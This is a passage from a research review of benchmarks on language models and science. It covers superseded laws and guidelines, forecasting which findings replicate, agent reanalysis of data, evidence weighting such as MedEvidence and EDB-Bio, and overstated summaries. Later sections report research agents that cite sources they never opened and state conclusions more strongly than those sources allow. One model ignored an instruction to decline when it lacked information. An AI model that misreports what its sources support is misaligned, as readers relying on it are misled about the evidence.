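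### Tests outside medicine

Changes in the law also have exact dates. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after November 2024, later than the training data of the models they tested. In one question, a tenant uses email to object to an eviction in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but email has been enough since then. Legal experts checked that each question's answer depended on which version of the statute applied.

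Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing at random would have got about half of those right. Scores below that suggest that the models were applying the old law, because the questions were designed so that the old law gives the wrong answer. Claude declined to answer 22 questions and was right on only 30% of the rest. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, although it was instructed to if it lacked the necessary information. Both models scored above 80% when the researchers supplied the version of the law in force on the relevant date.

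Prior and colleagues also tested the opposite error, with 113 questions about events that took place under an older version of a law. ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 50% of cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35%. As in TempoMed, recent models had trouble applying an older rule when it was the correct one for the date.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with Chinese statutes. Given a law and a date, GPT-5.4 named the version in force 60% of the time, and extended reasoning before the answer made no real difference. When the question supplied a version and asked whether it was in force on that date, reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 91%. Reasoning seems to help a model compare dates but not recall versions. Most errors in naming a version concerned only its identifying label, so the model might still have applied the right rule.

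Old material can also be harder for models to interpret. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could tell from US court opinions which earlier decisions a court had overruled. The models did worse on older cases.

Models seem to do better on general facts. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers with those in older benchmarks, where 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive answers were out of date by July 2025. In 70% of the comparisons, the models agreed more with current facts than with the old answers. But a fact such as who holds an office is simpler than a medical recommendation, and news reports repeat the new answer many times.

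There seems to be no equivalent test for superseded findings in psychology, economics or the natural sciences. *ScienceMeter* (2025) covers general science, but it tests whether models can learn new claims while keeping old ones, and its claims are so specific that they rarely contradict earlier work. A test of overturned conclusions would be harder to build in these fields because no official body announces when the accepted answer has changed. Researchers would first have to agree on the current conclusion, which they still haven't done for ego depletion, for example.

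## Can models tell which findings fail to replicate?

Psychology and neighbouring fields have a large record of replications, from which a model could recall that a finding failed a later test. If nobody has run such a test, the model could estimate how likely the finding is to hold up, or check the analysis against the original data. Skill at one of these tasks is little evidence of skill at another. For example, a student who has read in a textbook that a famous experiment failed to replicate may still be unable to predict whether a new finding will replicate.

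### Recalling known failures

A model's recall of failed replications matters most to someone who asks it what a field has found, but researchers have hardly tested it. There seems to be no systematic study of whether models mention these failures when people ask about famous findings such as ego depletion or power posing (the idea that holding an expansive posture for two minutes makes people bolder).

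Researchers could test this with a list of famous findings that have been hard to repeat, kept by The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The list includes power posing, and the magazine warns that the findings on it aren't necessarily wrong. A researcher could ask models whether power posing makes people bolder, record whether their answers mention the failed replications, and then ask directly whether the finding has replicated. A model that mentions the failures only when asked directly had the information but left it out of its first answer. The test would also need famous findings that did replicate, because otherwise a model that labeled every finding unreplicated would get a perfect score.

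The only evidence so far is anecdotal. The Aether Mug blogger used Kimi K2, o3 and Sonnet 4 to help compile a list of well-known findings that failed to replicate, then had to "de-hallucinate" the results. The models could presumably name some famous failures when asked, but this doesn't show whether they would mention them unprompted. The list also marks ego depletion as "did not replicate", citing the 2016 test. A researcher who graded models against that entry would penalize one for describing the 2025 result, which used longer tasks.

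Tests on retracted papers are a poor substitute for tests on failed replications. Models without search recognized only 12% to 18% of well-publicized retractions, but they have probably seen far more text about replications of ego depletion, which psychologists have argued about for a decade, than about a typical retraction.

### The first automated forecasts

Nobody has tried to replicate most findings, so a model usually has no outcome to recall and would have to predict one. Starting in 2020, papers in the journal PNAS reported that machine learning could predict which studies would replicate, and proposed using it to choose which ones to test. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, questioned this, partly because the newsletter's writers had already found that errors in machine learning affected hundreds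 of papers in over a dozen fields.

The SCORE programme, in which about half of the tested papers replicated, provided a larger test. Three teams built automated systems called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. In Synthetic Markets, software agents traded bets on whether a claim would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the three systems failed to separate replicable claims from the rest.

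The teams had many expert judgments but few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim. The systems' scores modestly matched the overall distribution of expert ratings, but a system can match that distribution while giving high ratings to the wrong claims.

Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was far from accurate enough to use on its own. The failure of SCORE's systems is only weak evidence about current language models, because SCORE began in 2019 and its systems were specialized forecasters rather than general chatbots.

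### Three rounds of a public challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a public contest between newer methods. Each team received hundreds of past replication outcomes to learn from, along with a set of claims whose outcomes were unknown. For each claim, teams saw the result in words, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect.) They then scored each claim's chance of replicating from 0 to 1. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and the published comparisons use its best set.

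| | Round 1 (October 2025) | Round 2 (to January 2026) | Round 3 (April to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth of scores | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
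| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth of scores | – | 33% | 29% |

A team that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten every entry in round 1. All ten teams did beat random scores, which average about 0.33.

The organizers then released the round 1 outcomes as extra training data. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, the median share of correct predictions rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2, and the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The best round 2 entries matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

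The published results of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* don't identify which entries used language models. The Center says only that teams might have used them, alone or as agents, alongside other kinds of machine learning. The rules require teams to publish descriptions of their methods when the contest ends, which should show which entries did. Until then, the challenge is evidence about automated forecasting in general, and it can't show how well ChatGPT or Claude would estimate the odds that a finding would replicate if a reader asked.

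### Why the third round went worse

The Brier score has three parts, which help to explain the drop:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

- Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of claims that replicated. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do, and forecasters can't change it.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between *r* and the replication rate among claims with the same score. It is high when a forecaster's high-scoring claims replicate much more often than its low-scoring ones.
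- Calibration error is the average squared gap between a score and the replication rate among claims with that score.

In the earlier example of ten findings, five of which replicated, the forecaster who always said 90% had no resolution and a calibration error of 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 0.25 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.41. The forecaster who used 80% and 20% correctly had a resolution of 0.3², or 0.09, and no calibration error, for a total of 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

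The Center for Open Science reports uncertainty of 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249 in the three rounds, so the third task was no harder in this sense. Resolution fell somewhat, as the gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims shrank from 45 percentage points to 32. Calibration probably mattered more. In round 3, the claims that teams were most confident about replicated much less often than their scores implied.

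The center suggests that teams expected too many successes, because 52% and 55% of the claims in the earlier rounds had replicated and only 46% did in round 3. This could explain the narrow misses but not the worst scores. A team with no knowledge of individual claims that answered 55% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.256 in round 3, and raising every probability in a calibrated forecast by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. Several teams scored much worse than 0.25, so they must have made larger errors, such as giving very high probabilities to claims that failed.

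The change in source may have contributed to those errors. In round 1, teams learned from other projects and had almost no success on SCORE claims. In round 2, they learned from SCORE outcomes and did well on other SCORE claims. In round 3, they faced claims from a health project and did worse again. The systems may have partly learned patterns specific to SCORE, such as which kinds of study tended to replicate successfully in that project. If so, a model that forecasts well on the collection used to train it might still forecast badly in the field a reader asks about.

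With only 41 claims, chance is also a plausible explanation. Even the difference between replication rates of 55% and 46% could easily be random. All 15 teams scored the same 41 claims, so a few surprising outcomes could have hurt many of them at once.

The organizers are aiming for a Brier score consistently below 0.20, according to the Center for Open Science. A score just under 0.25 is little better than a reader could get by knowing only that about half of findings replicate and giving each one a 50% chance.

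### How well do people forecast?

People who study a claim closely predict whether it will replicate better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked volunteers recruited mainly through academic mailing lists and social media to forecast replications of 28 classic experiments on social psychology and decision making. The volunteers had the original articles and the replication plans. They first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded bets in a market whose final price served as the group's forecast.

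Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated (57%), compared with average forecasts of 70% in the market and 65% in the survey. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting replication, each method was right about 18 findings. Predicting that all 28 would replicate would have been right about 16, only two fewer.

Some of the market's error came from optimism, which would be easy to correct. Lowering every price by 13 points would have made the average forecast equal to the replication rate and reduced the Brier score to about 0.20. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier markets by Gordon and colleagues, which found a similar overestimate of 14 points. In that analysis, prices were more strongly related to outcomes, and 73% of the market forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

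SCORE also recruited human forecasters, whose results are in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. One group used surveys and markets, and another discussed claims in small groups before making estimates. On 37 replications with samples large enough to give fairly clear answers, both groups had a median AUC of 0.76. The first group was right 73% of the time and the second 68%. The median team in round 2 of the challenge had a lower AUC, 0.66. But the human forecasters' test may have been easier, because a replication with a small sample can fail by chance, and nobody can predict that from the paper.

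Combining people and software may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let human participants trade in markets alongside software agents trained on hundreds of earlier replications. With a few exceptions, these mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of software agents alone.

A simple rule based on p-values can also compete with experts. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings replicated if the original p-value was below 0.005, compared with 28% of the other significant findings. If half of the claims fell into each group, a forecaster who gave 74% to the first and 28% to the second would have a Brier score of about 0.20. This score is optimistic because the percentages come from the same data as the outcomes. The challenge teams had p-values for many claims in round 1 and still could not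 beat 0.25, so the rule may also work less well for SCORE's broader mix of fields and methods. Any claim that a language model can judge replicability from a paper should include a comparison with this rule.

### Asking a model to play the participants

A language model can also forecast replication by simulating an experiment's participants. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o and three small open models. They used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project that had replicated nine of them and failed to replicate the other five. They generated 1,000 sets of answers to each study's questions and ran the usual statistical test on them. A significant effect in the original direction counted as a prediction that the study would replicate.

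The simulations rarely showed an effect for studies that had failed to replicate with people, but they also showed none for many studies that had replicated. Saynova and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. The best score was 0.77, for Mistral 7B on 11 studies, excluding settings that produced usable answers for only five studies. Predicting success for all 11 would have scored 0.78. Mistral did identify three of the four failures, all of which that approach would miss, but four cases are too few to show that the method works.

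The method is fragile because when the researchers reduced the randomness of the output, a model could give nearly the same answer every time. This made some simulated effects enormous and others impossible to calculate, and the latter counted as failed replications. The Many Labs 2 results had also been public since 2018, so the models might have learned about them in training. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly test forecasting, nor does it test recall, because nobody asked the models what had happened.

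### Running the replication

Models that can write and run code could check a claim instead of guessing whether it will replicate. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 39 SCORE papers whose claims human teams had already retested. Twenty claims had met the teams' criteria for success and 19 had not. Without the failures, an agent that always confirmed the published result would look perfect.

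In the main test, the agents had the new data and the human team's analysis code. They had to plan the analysis, translate the code into Python if necessary, run it and decide whether the claim had replicated. GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human team for 77% of the papers, o3 for 67%, GPT-4o for 62% and GPT-5-mini for 49%. Answering "replicated" every time would have been right for 51%. An agent that couldn't reach a conclusion got no credit, so the scores don't distinguish technical failures from wrong conclusions.

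GPT-5 disagreed with the human team on nine papers even though it had the data and code. Some errors arose when agents translated code inaccurately and got different numbers. GPT-5 did worse when it had only the data and had to write the analysis itself.

Finding new data was even harder. Of 19 studies whose replication data were available online, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and all required sources for only three. Many other studies can be replicated only by recruiting new participants, which these agents couldn't do. All four models are now old, and newer ones are much better at long coding tasks, so the scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) says the test has joined a public leaderboard, which should eventually provide results for newer models.

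### Checking the original data

Newer models have reanalysed published data on a larger scale. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and a dataset for each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study, without access to the original code. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies and reached the published conclusion in 80% of them. Its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% and within 0.20 in half. GPT-5.5 reached the published conclusion in 81% of studies, and the open model GLM-5.1 did so in 83%.

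Researchers can reasonably choose different variables or statistical methods, so a mismatch in effect size does not necessarily mean that somebody made an error. On 82 studies that both Claude and human analysts reanalysed, Claude's estimates were within 0.05 of the published effect in 40% of cases, compared with 28% for the human estimates. Claude agreed with the published conclusion in 95% of studies, and the human analysts did in 83%.

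Higher agreement is not necessarily better, because the human analysts were free to choose their own approach, while Claude may have followed one closer to the paper's. Claude could also have seen the papers during training. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for signs of copying and found none, and Claude's estimates were about as close to the published effects when it had only the abstract. But they note that having seen a study before could still have helped in less obvious ways.

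Even a correct reanalysis can't show that a finding would replicate, because it uses data shaped by the same chance variation as the original result. In the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.10 looked like 0.18 on average because only teams with significant results published. Anyone who reanalyses those teams' data correctly will get the same average of 0.18. Showing that the correlation is 0.10 requires data from new participants.

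If half of a set of findings would fail to replicate, as in SCORE, and a model confirms 95% of their conclusions from the original data, it rejects only 5 findings in every 100. Even if all 5 would fail to replicate, the model still confirms the other 45 failures. Its confirmation would therefore raise a reader's confidence in a finding from 50% to 53% at most. A rejection could be more informative, but only if the model mainly rejects findings that would fail to replicate rather than ones it has trouble analysing.

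SCORE's own results fit this reasoning. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports correlations of −0.23 to 0.30 between replicability, reproducibility (repeating the original analysis on the original data) and robustness (trying other reasonable analyses). Economics had the lowest replication rate but one of the highest reproducibility rates, at 70%, while education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproducibility rate, at 25%. The estimates are rough because some fields had few papers, but they don't support treating a successful reanalysis as a substitute for a replication.

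For most papers, a model couldn't reanalyze the data. SCORE's researchers found available data for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science. Without the data, a model has to assess the finding from the published report and any other studies it can find.

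## Do models give weak studies less weight than strong ones?

To test whether models can judge how much each study should count, as a careful reader would, researchers have given them the studies so that they don't have to recall or find them. The earliest large test compared models with systematic reviewers.

### Same studies, different conclusions

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model gets the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, as full text if it is freely available and otherwise as abstracts. It chooses "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the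 reviewers analysed the results but couldn't draw a conclusion from them.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models designed to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better, and extra training on medical text usually made models worse.

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of evidence from very low to high, and the models' accuracy rose with each step up that scale. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". The two results overlap because questions with that answer are concentrated where the evidence is least certain.

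One question was about a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic that compared daily testing of pupils and staff who had been near an infected person with sending them home for ten days. The reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. For infections with symptoms, the trial's estimate was compatible with anything from 25% fewer cases under daily testing to 22% more. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also relied on the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. A school that read this answer would think the trial had shown daily testing to be as safe as isolation, when the reviewers thought the evidence was too uncertain to tell. None of the 24 models got this question right.

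Models can also express too much uncertainty. When two small trials of surgical drainage seemed to conflict, DeepSeek V3 chose "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no difference.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the reviewers' scepticism towards low-quality studies. As further evidence, they report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which studies supported that answer. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, so the group with no supporting studies contains many questions that DeepSeek V3 finds hard for whatever reason.

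Accuracy still depended on certainty when models were given a more detailed prompt with instructions to describe each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20% with this prompt. The grading scale may have been too coarse to help, because it mainly ranked types of study and had only two levels for individual randomized trials, which made up the evidence in this benchmark.

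### Trials of bowling balls

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this acceptance of evidence goes. It took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, an unsuitable drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. The nine models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

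Without the trials, the models were more likely to call the effect of a strange substitute treatment uncertain. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's "uncertain" rate was 13 or more percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. One model described a SIM card as "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material.

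The models rarely expressed doubt. They may have treated the substitution as an exercise, but a doctor doing the same would presumably mention that the treatment was a bowling ball.

### Measuring the weight of each result

A choice among five answers doesn't show how much each study influenced the model. EDB-Bio, a benchmark that Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) introduced in October 2026 in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measures this directly:

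1. The model reads a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Researchers have tested the hypothesis, but the model doesn't see their result.
2. The model states the probability that the hypothesis is true.
3. It sees the result of a related experiment, such as one on a similar drug or another type of cell, including the size of the effect and its p-value.
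4. It states a new probability, and the process repeats for up to 16 results.
5. The hidden result determines whether the hypothesis counts as true.

The other hypotheses concern which genes cancer cells need to survive and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. In each of the three areas, half of the hypotheses are true.

Igoe and colleagues measure each change of mind in terms of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% is odds of 1 and 67% is odds of about 2. The weight of evidence, in units called decibans, is

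*w* = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

A result that moves a model from 50% to 67% doubles the odds and has a weight of about 3 decibans. A move from 20% to 33% also doubles the odds, so it has the same weight. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly a result shifts different models, even when the models have different starting probabilities.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one a higher probability 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 74% of the time. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

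The models scored badly because their probabilities were too low overall. Suppose a model gives every true hypothesis a 30% chance and every false one a 10% chance. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is the average of 0.7² and 0.1², which is 0.25.

Low probabilities might be sensible outside the benchmark, because most drugs probably don't have a large effect on most genes. Igoe and colleagues had to choose hypotheses so that half were true. When they told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved a little but ranking got worse.

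### Training on the score

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 32,000 examples from each area and named the resulting models Ibis0. They rewarded two of the three versions according to the Brier score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If a hypothesis has a probability *q* of being true and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

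*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The model can't change the last term, so the penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, and exaggerating or hedging increases it. The third version, a classifier that outputs a number instead of text, was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

Training improved calibration and ranking. The classifier reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. The two versions that output probabilities as text were better calibrated than the classifier but ranked hypotheses less well.

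Part of this improvement doesn't require training. Igoe and colleagues came close to Ibis0's calibration by applying a formula to the original models' probabilities. However, they needed known outcomes to fit the formula, and it couldn't improve the ranking.

The training also transferred poorly to new areas. When they trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its performance on the Brier score. The classifier stayed calibrated but lost its ability to rank hypotheses. It may have stayed calibrated only because half of the hypotheses were true in every area, so a field with a different base rate would be a harder test.

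### Too doubtful, yet too easily moved

Every model also changed its probabilities too much in response to individual results. This is compatible with the finding that the probabilities were too low, because a probability can change too much after a result and still be too low.

Suppose a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% chance of being true, and 45% of them are true. After a supportive result, it raises its estimate to 25%, but 50% of the hypotheses with such a result are true. Both estimates are too low. Even so, the model gave the result too much weight, because it tripled its odds (4.8 decibans) when the result justified raising them by only about a fifth (0.9 decibans). Measured in decibans, the update was more than five times as large as it should have been.

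Igoe and colleagues summarize this with a slope, which compares how much the odds should have changed with how much the model changed them. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means overreaction. Without reasoning first, the untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. The trained version that answers directly reached 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so it overreacted along the way even though its final forecasts were good.

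The order of the results also affected the conclusion, although it should not have. The classifier gave extra weight to results that appeared early in the input. Reasoning before answering reduced this bias in the Qwen3 models.

The models also didn't always give the most relevant experiments the most weight. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance to the hypothesis. Compared with that ranking, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way as the one in question. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than to specific measurements. Ibis0 followed the biologists' ranking most closely, but the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area.

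EDB-Bio covers relevance and statistical strength but barely covers study quality. Each result is a short, standardized entry, so a model doesn't have to identify missing data or a badly chosen comparison group, as the Cochrane reviewers did.

### Overconfident or underconfident?

MedEvidence seems to show that models are overconfident, and EDB-Bio that they are underconfident. The two tests use these words for different things.

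| | MedEvidence | EDB-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Trials of the treatment in question, often with their authors' conclusions | Standardized results from related experiments |
| What it answers | One of five categories | A probability |
| What counts as right | The reviewers' conclusion | The result of a hidden experiment |
| Typical error | A definite answer where the reviewers were uncertain | A probability that is too low |
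| Prominent models tested | DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

In EDB-Bio, "underconfident" means that a model gives hypotheses too low a probability, not that it hedges. A model that gives a 10% chance to hypotheses that are true 45% of the time is underconfident in this sense, even though it is far too confident that they are false.

The findings are compatible if models start with low probabilities and then adjust them too far in response to whatever they read. In EDB-Bio, the low starting probabilities pull the average down. In MedEvidence, the model reads a few trials that directly address the question, so adjusting too far would produce a definite answer from weak evidence. Authors' own conclusions may add to the effect, since they supply an interpretation of the numbers. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by asking the same models for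 probabilities on both benchmarks. Newer models might also do better on MedEvidence than the 2025 models did.

Requests for a summary are usually closer to MedEvidence, because the model reads papers in which authors argue for their findings. Overconfidence is therefore probably the greater risk.

### When expectation beats the record

Before weighing two conflicting studies, a reader has to decide whether they measured the same thing. For example, a test of ego depletion with a five-minute task and one with a 40-minute task can have different results without contradicting each other. In September 2026, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome used an invented puzzle to study this step in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*.

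Twelve laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying error has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are reversed. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records are reversed or neither is, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one is.

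The clues conflict. In a smaller version, laboratories A and B agree, B and C agree, but A and C disagree, so no answer fits all three. In the full puzzle, the best answer fits 23 of 24 clues, the runner-up fits 22, and the rest fit at most 21.

Zeevi and colleagues gave models 48 puzzles, each written both as plain logic and as scientific reports. In one set of reports, the second-best answer made the results look more like textbook biology than the best answer did. In another set, neither answer had that advantage. The table shows how often each model found the best answer.

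| Model | Plain logic | Reports, biology favours the runner-up | Reports, biology neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% |

When biology favoured the runner-up, Claude Opus 5 chose it in 71% of cases, compared with 2% when biology was neutral. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance.

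Zeevi and colleagues' instructions allowed for only one inconsistent clue, and the runner-up answer required two. They don't argue that fitting more clues is always better science, and it is often reasonable to give prior knowledge some weight. But Claude Opus 5 doesn't seem to have made a considered judgment in favour of the biology. It found the best answer 44% of the time when they asked it to put the reports into formal terms first, and 92% of the time when they added one sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. They still hadn't told it which reports belonged together, so Claude could evidently match them but often didn't.

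The gap between Claude and GPT models may not generalize, because the records are artificial and GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the reports and proposed which results count as expected biology.

Mo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their models followed the evidence even when it was absurd. One possible reason is that their trials stated the absurd result openly, so a model only had to repeat it. In the laboratory puzzle, a model had to connect 44 separate reports to see what the evidence implied, and it could skip that work by giving the answer that biology would normally suggest.

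### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A model can judge a study correctly and still overstate its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened results by applying them to a whole group instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into advice.

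One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week time frame.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When asked simply to summarize the abstracts, Llama 3.3 made such claims in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. Neither Claude model's count differed significantly from the count for the original abstracts.

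Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the number of summaries with broad claims. The number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad claims, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio. If half of the experts' summaries had contained such claims, about 83% of the models' summaries would have.

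The measure counts both minor and important changes as overgeneralizing. For example, it includes rewriting "surgery was associated with less cancer" as "surgery is associated with less cancer", which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the broader claims were justified. But if models drop doses, time limits and comparison groups from every study, readers cannot tell which results apply only under narrow conditions.

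Models that read only abstracts may get an exaggerated version of a paper's findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different parts of papers stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections, where authors usually explain their doubts. Models may also find scientific claims too convincing. In the survey *Generics in science communication*, models including DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and experts.

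### Newer models and longer reports

Systems that search for sources and write long reports also overstate conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett examined seven of them in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They define smoothing as stating a partly supported conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited documents allow.

To measure smoothing, the researchers used language models to pick out a report's main conclusions and search all its cited documents, once for support and once for objections and limits. Another model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. The table shows results for one of four sets of questions.

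| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact rates are uncertain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. The two people gave the same score only 58% of the time, though their scores were nearly always within one point of each other. The large differences between systems are more trustworthy than any single percentage. The systems ranked differently in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, where Claude models did best, so a reader can't assume that one company's models are always more cautious.

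Much of the smoothing may occur because models don't read the sources they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts, which can easily omit a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing the documents or the instruction alone was much less effective.

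Models can overstate a result even when experts have already judged how certain it is. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open models 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models could search for the reviews and usually found them. Their answers were supposed to match the reviewers' certainty, for example by using "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty. The most common failure was using the wrong strength of wording, which happened in between 19% and 33% of answers. Of those answers, 78% were worded too strongly. Gumus wrote the scoring rules alone, and physicians are still reviewing them.

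Gumus then hid the reviews, so the models had to find and weigh the trials themselves, and let them search only for studies that the reviewers could have found. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57, out of a maximum of 1. Some of that drop came from a limit on how long the models could work, since a run with twice the limit changed their ranking.

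## Why do outdated and discredited findings persist in model answers?

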